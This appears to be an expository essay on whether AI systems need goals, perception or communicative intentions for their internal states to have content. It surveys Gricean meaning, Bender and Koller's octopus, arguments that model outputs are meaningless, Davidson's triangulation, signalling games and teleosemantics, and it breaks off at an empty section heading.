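# Whether an AI system needs goals and perception for its internal states to have content

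## What it means for an internal state to be about something

An internal state of a person, an animal or a machine has content when it is about something and can therefore be right or wrong. A belief that the train leaves at eight is about a train and a time, and it is false if the train leaves at nine. Philosophers of mind have long asked how a physical state, such as a pattern of firing neurons, can be about anything. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, traces the modern form of this question to Franz Brentano in the nineteenth century and acknowledges that philosophers still have no agreed answer.

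The internal states of an artificial neural network are long lists of numbers, called activations, which change as input passes through the network. Researchers routinely describe these numbers as representing words, places or objects. People disagree about whether such descriptions are literally true, and about what a system needs for them to be true. Some focus on communication, while others ask whether the system pursues goals outside language and perceives its surroundings.

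A network that predicts the next word splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and estimates the probability of each possible next token. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how training compares this estimate with the token that actually came next and adjusts the network to make that token more probable in that context. When the network processes "she put the cup on the", a pattern of activations arises at the word "cup". That pattern might be about cups, about the word "cup" and the words that tend to appear near it, or about nothing.

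A simulated agent that finds its way to a target may not use language. It receives a view of a virtual room, chooses a movement, and earns a reward when it arrives. Suppose one of its activations rises whenever a wall is ahead, and the agent then turns. One could call that activation a wall detector, or just a step in the process that causes the turn, no more about anything than a light switch is.

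When a robot with a camera hears "bring me the cup", it has to connect the word "cup" with one object on the table. It can be unclear which part of the robot to examine when asking whether its internal states are about that object. In the robot system SayCan, a language model breaks an order into elementary actions while a separate control system handles seeing and moving, and the language model doesn't learn from whether the actions worked.

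### Content, representation and error

Content is what an internal state or a sentence is about, and it sets the conditions under which the state or sentence is correct. "There is a cup on the left" is true if there is a cup on the left. *Naturalising Representational Content* (Shea, 2013) gives commands conditions of satisfaction instead. If the cup stays on the table, "Pick up the cup" is unsatisfied rather than false. A robot that picks up cups may well need both kinds of state, those that describe its surroundings and those that direct its actions.

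A representation is an internal state that has content and that the system uses because of what it is about. A misrepresentation is an incorrect representation. In one of Shea's examples, certain cells in a rat's hippocampus, a region of the brain, fire according to where the rat is, and the rat relies on them to work out a route to food. If the cells fire for the wrong place, the rat sets off in the wrong direction and goes hungry.

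The example also shows why it is useful to attribute content to internal states. A complete account of which cells excite which muscles would explain every movement of the rat without mentioning food or places. Shea argues that this account would leave out how the rat's inner workings connect with its surroundings. Representations explain why the rat's behaviour succeeds in those surroundings when they are correct, and why it fails when they are incorrect.

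Intrinsic content is content that a state has whether or not an outside interpreter assigns it. Percent signs and stop signs lack it because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains, their meaning comes from collective arrangements among people. Thoughts seem to have their meaning without any such arrangement. Coelho Mollo and Millière state that intrinsic content may depend on a system's history and its links to the world, so the word "intrinsic" is slightly misleading in suggesting that only what is inside the head or the chip matters. For example, the same circuit might be about something else, or about nothing, if it were wired into a different machine.

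The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs if treating it as a believer predicts its behaviour well, whether or not particular inner states carry the content. He thought the patterns we pick out by treating it this way are real even if nobody notices them. Shea regards this as a workable theory, at least for beliefs and desires, but he reserves the word "realism" for theories on which identifiable physical parts of the system carry the content. Most researchers who study the insides of neural networks are looking for such parts.

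### Why smoke cannot be wrong about fire

A state needs more than a reliable correlation with something to be about it, because a state that is about something can be wrong about it. Smoke reliably accompanies fire because fire causes it, and an observer can learn of the fire from the smoke. But smoke cannot be wrong about fire. If a machine fills a theatre with smoke and an usher shouts "fire", only the usher has made a mistake.

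Grice's *Meaning* (1957) distinguishes two kinds of meaning. Spots mean measles only if the patient has measles, so nobody can sensibly say "Those spots meant measles, but he hadn't got measles". Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, but a conductor can ring three times on a half-empty bus, and then the signal is false. Content must also be able to be false. However, the bell's meaning depends on a convention among people, so it cannot serve as the model for a state with intrinsic content.

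An internal state also correlates with too many things for correlation alone to determine what it is about. Every effect carries information about its causes, and the navigating agent's activation correlates with the wall, with the pattern of pixels the wall produces, and with the turn that follows. Choosing the strongest correlation doesn't solve the problem. As Shea notes, a neural representation usually correlates best with its immediate neighbours in the brain, and much less well with anything in the outside world.

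If an internal state is about whatever causes it, it can never be mistaken. Suppose that dogs usually set off a certain state in an animal's brain, and one evening a fox in poor light sets it off too. We would naturally say that the animal mistook the fox for a dog. But on this view the state is about dogs-or-foxes, so it was right about the fox. Any other apparent error can be explained away by adding its cause to the things the state is about. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

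Correlation is not enough to make an internal state about something. Coelho Mollo and Millière report wide agreement among philosophers of cognitive science on two further requirements. The system must use the state as a source of information, and there must be a standard by which the state can fail. The most popular source of such a standard is function, meaning what a part or system is supposed to do, which is usually fixed by the selection, learning or design that produced it. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts helped their owners survive by pumping it. Some cells in the visual cortex likewise have the function of detecting edges, and they misrepresent when an optical illusion makes them fire with no edge present. Theories on which content depends on functions are called teleosemantic. The agreement is among people who want to explain content in terms of natural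 causes and histories, and someone who starts from communication or conscious experience need not accept it.

### Intentions, goals and perception

Much of the argument about AI turns on three conditions that usually occur together in people, which makes them easy to run together.

A communicative intention is a speaker's intention to get something across to an audience. In Grice's analysis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, the speaker intends an utterance to have some effect on an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention. A non-communicative goal is a condition of success that can be met without anyone understanding a message, such as reaching food or making a program run. Perception is input caused by the system's present surroundings and not passed on through someone's words.

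It isn't hard to pull these apart:

- A woman composing a letter in her head, in a dark and silent room, has a communicative intention while perceiving next to nothing.
- A program that searches for a proof of a theorem has a non-communicative goal. It needs no audience and no view of its surroundings.
- A thermometer on a roof receives input from its surroundings, but has nothing to say to anyone and pursues nothing.

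Next-word prediction is hard to classify as a communicative or non-communicative goal. A prediction can be correct without anyone understanding anything, so on a literal reading the goal is non-communicative. But the prediction is correct only because it matches another piece of text, so people who tie content to goals outside language either do not count prediction as a goal that gives states content, or count it only if it brings some further goal with it.

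Whether a condition is necessary for content and whether it is sufficient are separate questions. If perception is necessary, no system without it has content, so a single contentful state in a system that perceives nothing would refute the claim. The roof thermometer is a possible counterexample to the claim that perception is sufficient, which implies that every perceiving system has content. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that neither having a body nor handling images as well as words is necessary or sufficient for content. In their view, some language models trained only on text have states with content, and placing an unchanged language model in a robot gives it no new contentful states.

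Some positions are more modest. Goals and perception might be sufficient for content together, even if neither is sufficient alone. Or a condition might be necessary for only some contents. Perhaps a system must have had a sense of smell to represent the smell of coffee, but needs no particular sense to represent the number seven. The time at which a system meets a condition can also matter, since it may pursue a goal throughout training but not afterwards.

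The word "grounding" often comes up in debates about perception and has several meanings. Referential grounding is the connection between a representation and the thing in the world it is about. Sensorimotor grounding is the connection between a word or concept and sensory or motor representations in the same system, as when the word "football" is tied to the look of a pitch and the feel of a kick. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad popularized the word with his symbol grounding problem, the problem of explaining how symbols could mean anything to a system that can only connect them to more symbols.

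### Three questions to keep apart

One question is whether a state has content at all. For the navigating agent, the question is whether the activation that rises near walls can be right or wrong about anything, or only makes the agent turn.

Another question is which content a state has. If the agent's activation has content, it could be about walls, obstacles of any sort, or a certain pattern of pixels. Psychologists disagree about the same kind of question, for instance whether infants represent what other people believe or only track how they behave. Shea chooses not to separate the two questions, because his theory aims to answer both at once. But they are worth separating for AI systems, because evidence can bear on one and not the other. An experiment might give good reason to think that a state in the word predictor has content, but no reason to think the state is about cups rather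 than the word "cup".

The remaining question is whether the system's words, or its other outputs, mean anything. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, distinguish linguistic meaning, which an expression has by the conventions of a language, from speaker meaning, which is what somebody intends to convey by using it. Their example is the sentence "She left the company in a strong position", in which either she or the company could be in the strong position. English allows both readings, and a human author would normally have meant one of them. If a language model produces the sentence, there may be no fact about which one it meant.

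Whether a system's words have meaning does not follow automatically from whether its inner states have content. A rat's hippocampus may represent things even though the rat has no words, and a program that strings sentences together at random produces words with no content behind them. Coelho Mollo and Millière propose that an output is meaningful independently of any reader when inner states with intrinsic content help to cause it. Someone who thinks that words mean something only when a speaker intends to communicate could accept that the inner states have content and still reject this proposal. Millière and Buckner treat the ability to refer to things as something a model could have without communicative intentions.

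None of the three questions is about whether a system understands anything or is conscious. Cells in the visual cortex can represent an edge without understanding edges. A person walking down a busy street adjusts each step to the people ahead, and Shea counts the processing behind this as the use of representations even though much of it is unconscious. As the term is usually used, content requires much less than understanding or consciousness, and a language model could have it while lacking both. Some philosophers hold that content itself comes from conscious experience, and on their view a language model without conscious experience would have no content.

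### The main answers

The table lists the main views on where content comes from. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the clearest statement of the communication-first view for AI in 2020, when they imagined an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable and learns to imitate the messages.

| Answer | Where content or meaning comes from |
|---|---|
| Communication first | From the intentions that speakers use expressions to convey |
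| Goals | From the part a state plays in bringing about some success, such as reaching food |
| Perception | From links between a state and what the system senses of its surroundings |
| Structure or inference | From relations among states, which mirror relations among things (as on a map) or settle what follows from what |
| Consciousness | From what it is like to be in the state |

Some theories combine goals and structure, for example by using a system's goals to determine when a map is wrong and the map's structure to determine what it shows. Shea goes further and suggests that different kinds of system may get their content in different ways, with no one feature common to them all.

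### Probes and interventions

Most of the evidence about what goes on inside a network comes from two techniques, probes and interventions. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property off a network's internal activations. For the navigating agent, researchers record its activations over many runs, label each record "wall ahead" or "no wall", fit the classifier to some of the records and test it on the rest. If the classifier does well, the activations carry information about walls, as smoke carries information about fire, but the agent may not use that information. An intervention is a deliberate change to internal activations, made to see whether behaviour changes as the supposed content predicts. If researchers write "wall ahead" into the activations while the path is clear, and the agent swerves, then the agent does use that state. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite a case involving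 Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's pieces. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a network trained only to predict moves from transcripts of games. When they altered its activations so that a piece counted as "mine" instead of "yours", the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. The network evidently relies on that state. It is harder to say whether the state is about a board, which the network never received as input, or about patterns in the transcripts, since both readings predict the same change in the moves.

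## Arguments that content comes from communication

When people talk, they want someone else to understand something. Those who deny that language models mean anything often start from this fact, because nobody behind a model's sentences seems to want that. Their arguments are mostly about words, and showing that a system without communicative intentions has no internal states with content would take much more argument.

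### What a speaker intends

Grice developed his account of speaker meaning by rejecting simpler ones, including the view that to mean something is just to try to make someone believe it. A man who plants B's handkerchief near the scene of a murder is trying to make the detective believe that B did it, but he doesn't mean anything by the handkerchief.

For Grice, a person who means something must not only make their intention open but also rely on the audience's recognising it. Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, wanting her to believe that John is dead and to see that he wants her to believe it. But the head would convince her whatever she thought of his intentions, so this isn't enough for meaning. Grice also compares two ways of alerting Mr X to his wife's affair. A photograph of her with Mr Y would make Mr X suspicious even if he found it by accident. A drawing would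 do so only if he thought the artist was informing him of something, and not just doodling. Only the artist means something, because only the artist relies on Mr X's recognising the intention.

Grice hoped to explain what a sentence means in general through what people intend to communicate by using it, which is how most readers understand him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*. He noticed that traffic lights are an awkward case. A red light means that traffic must stop, yet it would be odd to say that anyone in particular meant this by the latest change to red. He thought that the meaning still referred back in some way to somebody's intentions. On this approach, a machine with no intentions can produce meaningful signals, provided that people with intentions set up the arrangement.

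### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Bender and Koller (2020) applied this way of thinking to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They define form as any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation M, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intention that people can use e to evoke. Understanding an utterance means getting from e to i. A second relation, C, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning in a language. A speaker picks an expression whose conventional meaning suits the intention, and the listener infers the intention from the expression and what they know about the situation and the speaker. Bender and Koller argue that a system trained on form alone can learn neither M nor C, because it encounters only expressions and not the intentions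 or conventional meanings paired with them.

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes a thought experiment in which A and B are stranded on two islands and chat in English by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the undersea cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It manages small talk well. But when A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B's attempt went, the octopus can only send "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say in reply to similar messages. When a bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help her.

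The story is meant to show that the octopus's training lacked the ropes, coconuts and bears that B's replies depended on, which never passed along the cable. It also shows how much A contributes. She finds sense in "Cool idea, great job!" because English speakers normally intend something by such words.

Bender and Koller also describe a model that trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, never sees what any program does, and then has to run one. They call this test ridiculous because the text of the programs does not contain the information the model would need. They concede that real code includes unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs, and that a learner able to interpret these would have part of the missing information.

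Bender and Koller also tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" The blog post *To Dissect an Octopus* reports that the writer Gwern Branwen later got reasonable-sounding bear advice and correct arithmetic from its successor, GPT-3, with careful prompting. The post treats the octopus as an illustration, not as a test that a model could pass. That is a fair reading of Bender and Koller's purpose, but they also predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. No single success can refute that prediction, because it requires only that the system fail some test.

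The octopus lacks access to both people's intentions and coconuts, and the story doesn't separate the two. It is persuasive mostly because the octopus has no access to coconuts. If the octopus had a camera on each island, it might learn a lot about the word "coconut" before it had any idea what A wanted. Someone could therefore accept the story as an argument for perception without concluding that communicative intentions are needed. Bender and Koller's evidence from child development bears more directly on communication. In one of the experiments they cite, toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a word from an adult who was attending to the same object with them, but not from a speaker behind a screen. This shows how children learn words, but not that words can't be learned any other way.

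Bender and Koller consider whether a network's internal states might be meanings, and conclude that they are not. They argue that the states come with no interpretation that would let anyone check them for truth, and that the states wouldn't enable the octopus to build a catapult. This is a reason to deny that the states are the meanings of English sentences, but they might still be about something else, such as words and how people use them.

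### The argument that a model's outputs are meaningless

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that a chatbot's sentences lack even a literal meaning. Its premises are that words mean something on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and that language models cannot have such intentions.

The case for requiring intentions begins with ambiguity. In one example, Sita sees a piece of sports equipment in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone around her can see what the object is and takes her to be talking about sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most of us to judge her statement false, and since the listeners' reading would make it true, they conclude that Sita's own intention must settle what "bat" means here. They make the same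 point about pronouns and about words like "tall", which need a comparison class because a boy of five may be tall for his age but short for a human being.

They answer the objection that plenty of words are neither ambiguous nor dependent on context by arguing that any string of letters has endlessly many possible interpretations, and only an arbitrary convention gives it the one it has in English. A speaker therefore has to adopt one set of conventions rather than another. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada and may be about a car in Britain, and Sita's intention decides which English she is speaking. But in Toronto she can't mean the back of a car if she has no reason to think her audience will understand that.

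These intentions can be so modest that a child with no concept of a convention can have them. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account, a speaker has an implicit belief about what a word means when she has a concept that corresponds to it, and an implicit intention when a thought containing that concept explains what she says. For example, if Sita's concept of the animal leads her to say "bat", she means the animal.

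They deny that language models have even these implicit attitudes. Tokens often don't match units of meaning, and "bat" gets the same code whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can process images or protein data in much the same way as text, so they see no reason to think that its activations represent the input as language. Training adjusts the network only to predict tokens. When someone asks Sita the way from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers a subway line and chooses words to convey it, whereas a language model computes probabilities and picks the next token partly at random.

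The point about "bat" is weaker than it looks. The token starts with the same list of numbers every time, but each layer of a transformer changes that list based on the surrounding tokens, so the activations at "bat" after a paragraph on cricket differ from those after a paragraph on caves. And even though one transformer can learn about proteins, another trained on English could still have states specific to English.

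Hattiangadi and Schoubye consider four lines of resistance:

- **History.** Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen think words can refer through their past use. Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it. She says something false about Peano, even though her only belief about him is wrong, because she got the name from people who used it for him. A model gets its words from people too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a name takes an intention to use it as others do. If Lucy gives the name to her pet aardvark, she is no longer talking about the mathematician.
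- **Causes.** Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever propose that a name in an AI system refers to the dominant cause of the information associated with it. But many men share the name Muhammad. If a famous boxer dominates the training text, a chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer.
- **Role in reasoning.** Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill suggest that a word such as "and" gets its meaning from the inferences people draw with it, which a model can reproduce. The reply is that an electronic circuit can have the same pattern, with voltages where the logician has truths. The pattern amounts to "and" only if the items it joins already express something true or false.
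- **Copying.** Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare a model with a photocopier. A copy of *Silent Spring* is meaningful although the copier intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree about the copier, because it preserves Rachel Carson's text. A model, they argue, is not sensitive to whether text is intelligible. If a community wrote text with the same statistics as English but wildly different meanings, a model trained on it would give the same outputs.

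The answer to the copying argument seems to prove too much. A photocopier would also make the same marks in both communities, yet its copies would be meaningful in both. So a model's insensitivity to meaning can't be what makes its outputs meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a stronger argument when they say that copies preserve a particular author's text, since a model composes sentences that nobody wrote.

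They explain why chatbots' outputs appear meaningful by comparing them to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to look like Sita's sentence. A passer-by automatically reads the trail as if an English speaker had written it. They call this "ersatz meaning", and accept that people can learn a great deal by reading chatbots' outputs the same way.

In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton argues against requiring communicative intentions. A two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie communicates without the complicated intention Grice describes. This counts against Grice's full analysis as a condition on all language. It is a weaker objection to Hattiangadi and Schoubye. A child who says "want" because she wants the cookie may have all the implicit attitudes they require. Leighton also points to users' intentions. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft an email, reads it and sends it presumably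 means something by it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye draw a conclusion about outputs, but they defend their second premise with claims about what happens inside the model. They hold that activations are as open to interpretation as marks on paper, and that a language model stores no information about what words mean. If they are right, none of the model's states is about bats or New York. They allow, however, that any implicit beliefs a model had would be about statistical correlations between tokens. Such beliefs could be wrong, so a model that had them would have states with content, though not the content people usually suppose. In their story about Sita, the concept of the animal comes first and gives the word its meaning. They explain the meaning of words by inner states, and offer no argument that inner states get their content from communication.

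### Models that represent writers' intentions

Experiments can partly settle whether anything in a language model functions as an intention. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that to predict text well, a model must infer something about the person who wrote it. A writer who thinks that rutabagas are sentient probably has other unusual beliefs, and the next sentence may depend on them. Andreas claims that models sometimes form rough representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these shape the model's text much as the writer's own states would.

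Andreas illustrates the idea with an artificial encyclopedia. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both, contradictions included. Each article lists ten propositions by one author, without labelling the author's type. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles. Of the articles it generated, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% fitted a B-type author, and 36% fitted only an O-type author. A probe on the activations at the fifth token recovered the author's type in 98% of new articles. When Andreas started the network in the average state for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

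He also discusses a 2017 experiment in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. One unit predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable. Fixing that unit at its highest or lowest value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews, so the network uses the information as well as carrying it.

One can represent an intention without having it. A novelist can represent a poisoner's intentions in detail, and let them determine what the poisoner says, without intending to poison anyone. Andreas himself denies that the encyclopedia network as a whole has communicative intent, since its articles don't reflect any coherent set of beliefs. He says only that one can make it act like an A-type author.

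The harder case is the review network with its sentiment unit fixed at the maximum, because the unit then drives the writing as a reviewer's attitude would. But a person who wants to warn others about a bad product will try again, more bluntly, if readers miss the point. Neither experiment tests for anything like this, and neither network has an audience whose reactions it could take into account. The evidence supports the claim that the network represents an attitude, but gives little reason to think that it aims to communicate it.

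On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's thin definition, however, an implicit intention is just a connection from internal representations to behaviour, and the sentiment unit comes close to that. They would presumably answer that the unit represents a pattern of words rather than an attitude. This would be hard to settle with a probe, because favourable attitudes and favourable words occur together. If Andreas is right about the unit, a system can have states with content without having communicative intentions of its own. Those states would still depend partly on communication, since people with intentions wrote the reviews.

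### Thought that needs a second person

The philosopher Donald Davidson extended the demand for communication from words to thought. In *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, Davidson (2001) holds that a creature can have thoughts only if it and another creature understand each other. As Ludwig (2011) lays out the argument in *Triangulation Triangulated*, desires, intentions and similar attitudes all require a background of beliefs, having a belief requires having the concept of a belief, and having that concept requires language. Davidson's example is a man who is surprised to find no coin in his pocket. He realises that his earlier belief was wrong, so he must have the idea of a world that doesn't depend on what he believes. Davidson thought that this idea can arise only through communication with somebody who may see the same world differently.

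Donald Davidson compared communication to measuring distance by triangulation. An observer who cannot move can tell what direction an object is in but not how far away it is. Sighting the object from both ends of a line of known length gives the distance, because the object is where the two lines of sight cross. In communication, the two speakers are at the two ends, and their shared language is the line between them.

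Triangulation is also meant to settle what a response is a response to. *Triangulating on Thought and Norms* describes a television viewer whose reaction may have a chain of causes that includes the television set, the cable box in the yard, events in the Middle East and the Big Bang. When two people respond alike to something, and also respond to each other's responses, Davidson takes their thoughts to be about the cause on which their two causal chains converge.

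Davidson admits that his case falls short of a proof. Ludwig shows how one person alone could have a use for the idea of a false belief. Someone sees what looks like a man on a hillside, walks closer, and finds a withered tree. The two views come from the same person at different times. Montminy, in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*, argues that Davidson's reasons show at most that a thinker must be able to triangulate, not that it must ever have done so. Montminy's example is a Robinson Crusoe who has been alone all his life. Triangulation also does not ensure that thoughts are about distant objects, because when two similar creatures look at a tree, the patterns of stimulation at their eyes are similar too.

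Davidson's argument is about the beliefs and other attitudes of whole thinkers, but Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin apply a similar idea to processes inside the brain. Raleigh's *Tolerant Enactivist Cognitive Science* describes their view that basic perception and action involve no content. On this view, simple organisms can be directed at things around them, but their states are neither true nor false. Content arises only where a community has public symbols and norms for using them. Hutto and Myin challenge those who disagree to explain how the kind of information that smoke carries about fire could become something that can be false. They add that if an inner structure guides behaviour by matching the surroundings, the match explains the behaviour and content adds nothing to the explanation.

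Raleigh sympathises with the social account but doubts that it rules out content inside the head. The digits on a calculator have meaning only because of human arithmetic, yet it is still useful to identify the part of the calculator that carries the one. States inside the head could likewise have content that derives from a social practice. By the same reasoning, so could the internal states of a language model trained on human writing.

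### Rats, infants and the order of explanation

Grice explains what a bus conductor's bell means by the conductor's intention that the passengers believe the bus is full. He doesn't explain how that intention comes to be about the bus, and appealing to another communicative intention would raise the same question about that one. So communicative intentions may well be the source of the meaning of words, but they can't be the first source of content. This isn't an objection to Grice's account, since he took thoughts for granted, or to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's. Davidson avoids the regress by holding that thought and communication emerge together.

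Rats are a problem for the view that only creatures with language have internal states with content. In 2013 Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster recorded from place cells, which track location in the hippocampus, while rats searched an open arena. Before a rat set off for a remembered food site, the cells often fired in a sequence that traced a path to it. The cells were therefore firing for places where the rat was not, even though the rat was not communicating with anyone about them.

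Davidson could accept all this and deny only that the rat has beliefs. Hutto and Myin have to say that the sequence matches the arena and guides the run, yet is never correct or incorrect. But a mismatch would then explain a failed run, and other theorists mean more or less that kind of mismatch by "misrepresentation". Raleigh worries that several of Hutto and Myin's disagreements with their opponents risk becoming verbal, and this looks like one of them.

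Infants raise a similar difficulty. Bender and Koller cite a study in which babies of 10 to 11 months took account of whether an adult's eyes were open when deciding whether to follow the adult's gaze. A child who learns the word "dog" by attending to a dog together with a parent seems to need some way of representing the dog before learning the word. Davidson responds that we have no vocabulary for the stages between a mind without thoughts and one with them. Even if he is right, our lack of vocabulary is no reason to say that the infant's states lack content.

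The paper *Language without communication intention* argues that a language could flourish in a community where nobody had communicative intentions, as long as its members were disposed to take certain sights and sounds as meaning something. This account explains meaning through the hearer rather than the speaker. But a hearer who takes a sound to mean that rain is coming is already in a state with content, and the origin of that content still has to be explained.

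### Signals without intentions

In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis described a game that offers a way to explain how content could come from communication. Food is on the left or the right with equal probability. A sender sees where it is and sends signal A or B. A receiver sees only the signal and goes left or right. If the receiver finds the food, both get a reward. Neither signal means anything at first. The receiver will always find the food if both players use A for left and B for right, or if both use the reverse.

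Lewis's players were rational agents who reasoned about each other. Brian Skyrms later showed that much simpler players can also arrive at a code. In one model, the sender has an urn for each location of the food, each holding a ball marked A and a ball marked B. The sender draws from the urn for the actual location, sends the signal on the ball, and puts the ball back. The receiver has an urn for each signal, each holding a ball marked "left" and a ball marked "right", and chooses its act in the same way. After every success, each player adds another ball like the one it just drew to the urn it came from. Raffaele Argiento and colleagues proved in 2009 that, for this game, the procedure leads to one of the perfect codes in the long run with probability one.

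Skyrms measures the information that a signal carries about a state by how much the signal changes the probability of that state:

information = log₂ [P(state given signal) / P(state)]

At the start, A makes no difference to the chance that the food is on the left, so it carries log₂(0.5/0.5) = 0 bits. Suppose that in the first round the food is on the left, the sender draws A and the receiver goes left. The sender's urn for "left" then holds two A balls and one B ball, so A has a probability of 2/3 when the food is on the left, and still 1/2 when it is on the right. Given A, the chance that the food is on the left is now (1/2 × 2/3) / (1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 4/7, and A carries log₂[(4/7)/(1/2)], or about 0.19 bits. Once the sender always uses A for left and B for right, the chance that the food is on the left given A is 1, and A carries log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit.

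Nothing in the procedure requires an intention. The urns have no intention to make anyone recognise anything, yet an arbitrary convention emerges, of the sort that Hattiangadi and Schoubye thought a speaker had to pick up. The players needn't be whole animals either. Place cells could be the sender, and the circuits that choose a route could be the receiver. Researchers have also trained pairs of neural networks to play similar games about images.

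Skyrms's measure does not by itself identify when a signal is false. Suppose the sender gets each location wrong one time in ten. A now carries log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits, of information about food on the left. This figure is an average over many rounds and doesn't single out the round in which A led the receiver away from the food. Smoke carries information about fire in the same sense. It is natural to call A a mistake in that round because A came to guide the receiver left through earlier rounds in which the receiver found food there. This history gives the signal a function, and the success behind it was getting fed, which doesn't depend on anyone understanding a message.

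## Theories in which goals fix content, and their rivals

Teleosemantics takes the reasoning for why a misleading signal in Lewis's game is a mistake and applies it to internal states. Roughly, a state is about whatever had to be true for the behaviour it guides to succeed, where "success" means the kind of outcome that led evolution or learning to keep that behaviour. Such an outcome can be finding food or reaching a target in a simulation.

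### From information to function

Fred Dretske's 1981 theory starts from correlation. A state N indicates a condition F only if F holds every time N occurs (P(F|N) = 1). *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner 2022) explains why this leaves too little room for error. A state that meets the requirement can be wrong only after the animal has left the surroundings it learned in. But real animals make mistakes while they are still learning, and their surroundings rarely offer perfect signals of anything important.

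By 1988 Dretske had settled for weaker correlations and relied more on learning. He distinguished what triggers a movement from what set up the connection between the trigger and the movement. Suppose certain neurons trigger a bird's peck at a seed. They control pecking only because, in the past, the bird got seeds by pecking when they fired. On Dretske's account, this learning gives the neurons the function of indicating seeds. If they later fire in response to a pebble, they misrepresent it as a seed.

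In 1984, Ruth Millikan started from the part of the system that uses a state, which she called the state's consumer. In Shea's account of the classic example, a honeybee dances in the hive and other bees fly off to search for nectar. Natural selection kept their response to a given dance pattern because flying to a certain place after seeing that pattern tended to get them nectar. So the dance directs them to that place, and a bee that flies elsewhere has not followed the direction.

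On this approach, a state can be about something even if it is usually wrong. An animal that bolts at every rustle will mostly flee when no predator is there. But missing one predator could kill it, and Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that frequent false alarms can be worth tolerating. The alarm is still about predators, because the few occasions when a predator was there explain why the animal has the alarm.

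*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) lists three sources of function in Shea's 2018 theory: natural selection, contribution to an individual's own persistence, and learning from feedback. An outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped create or reinforce the disposition to behave in the way that produced it. Learning from feedback matters most for AI, because a system can learn without offspring or a body to keep alive.

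Despite their differences, these theories tell much the same story about a simple state:

1. The state carries information about some condition, because the two tend to occur together.
2. Another part of the system uses the state to guide behaviour.
3. That behaviour tended to succeed when the condition held.
4. Selection or learning kept the arrangement because of those successes.

The state then has the function of occurring when the condition holds. It misrepresents when it occurs and the condition doesn't hold.

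### An agent that approaches green patches

A hypothetical simulated agent has an inner unit that fires when and only when a green patch is in view. When the unit fires, the agent goes to the patch. A green patch appears in 50 of 100 trials, and there is food at the patch in 40 of them. There is also food in 5 of the 50 trials without a patch.

The chance of food is therefore 80% when the unit fires and 10% when it doesn't. By Skyrms's measure, firing carries log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit of information about a green patch, and log₂(0.8/0.45), or about 0.83 bits, about food. If correlation alone fixed content, the unit would be about green.

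Now suppose that engineers trained the agent by rewarding it for reaching food. When it happened to approach a patch while the unit was firing, it usually found food, and the reward strengthened the connection between the unit and approaching. The connection exists because of the food, so the unit's content is plausibly food.

Suppose instead that the engineers rewarded the agent for reaching green patches, whether or not they had food. The same connection would grow, and the finished agent could be exactly like the first. But food had nothing to do with it this time, so the unit's content is green. If we also treat the unit's silence as a signal that the thing is absent, the two agents make different numbers of errors:

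| Trials | Unit | Trained to reach food | Trained to reach green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 with a green patch and food | Fires | Correct | Correct |
| 10 with a green patch and no food | Fires | Wrong | Correct |
| 5 with food and no green patch | Silent | Wrong | Correct |
| 45 with neither | Silent | Correct | Correct |

The first agent is wrong in 15 trials and the second in none, although they have the same sensor and the same pattern of firing. Both agents make ten journeys to patches without food, which are failures for the first agent but successes for the second. We can explain the first agent's failures by saying that its unit misrepresented the patches.

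Several theorists would reject this reading. On Dretske's 1981 theory, the content is green in both agents, because only green is present every time the unit fires. Karen Neander, who prefers contents close to what a system can detect, would probably agree, and treat food as the reason detecting green was useful. William Ramsey argues that a state which merely responds reliably to something works only as a relay switch, so he would deny that the unit represents anything in either agent. Theorists who assign content by interpreting behaviour have no reason to distinguish two agents that behave alike.

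### From a system's job to its contents

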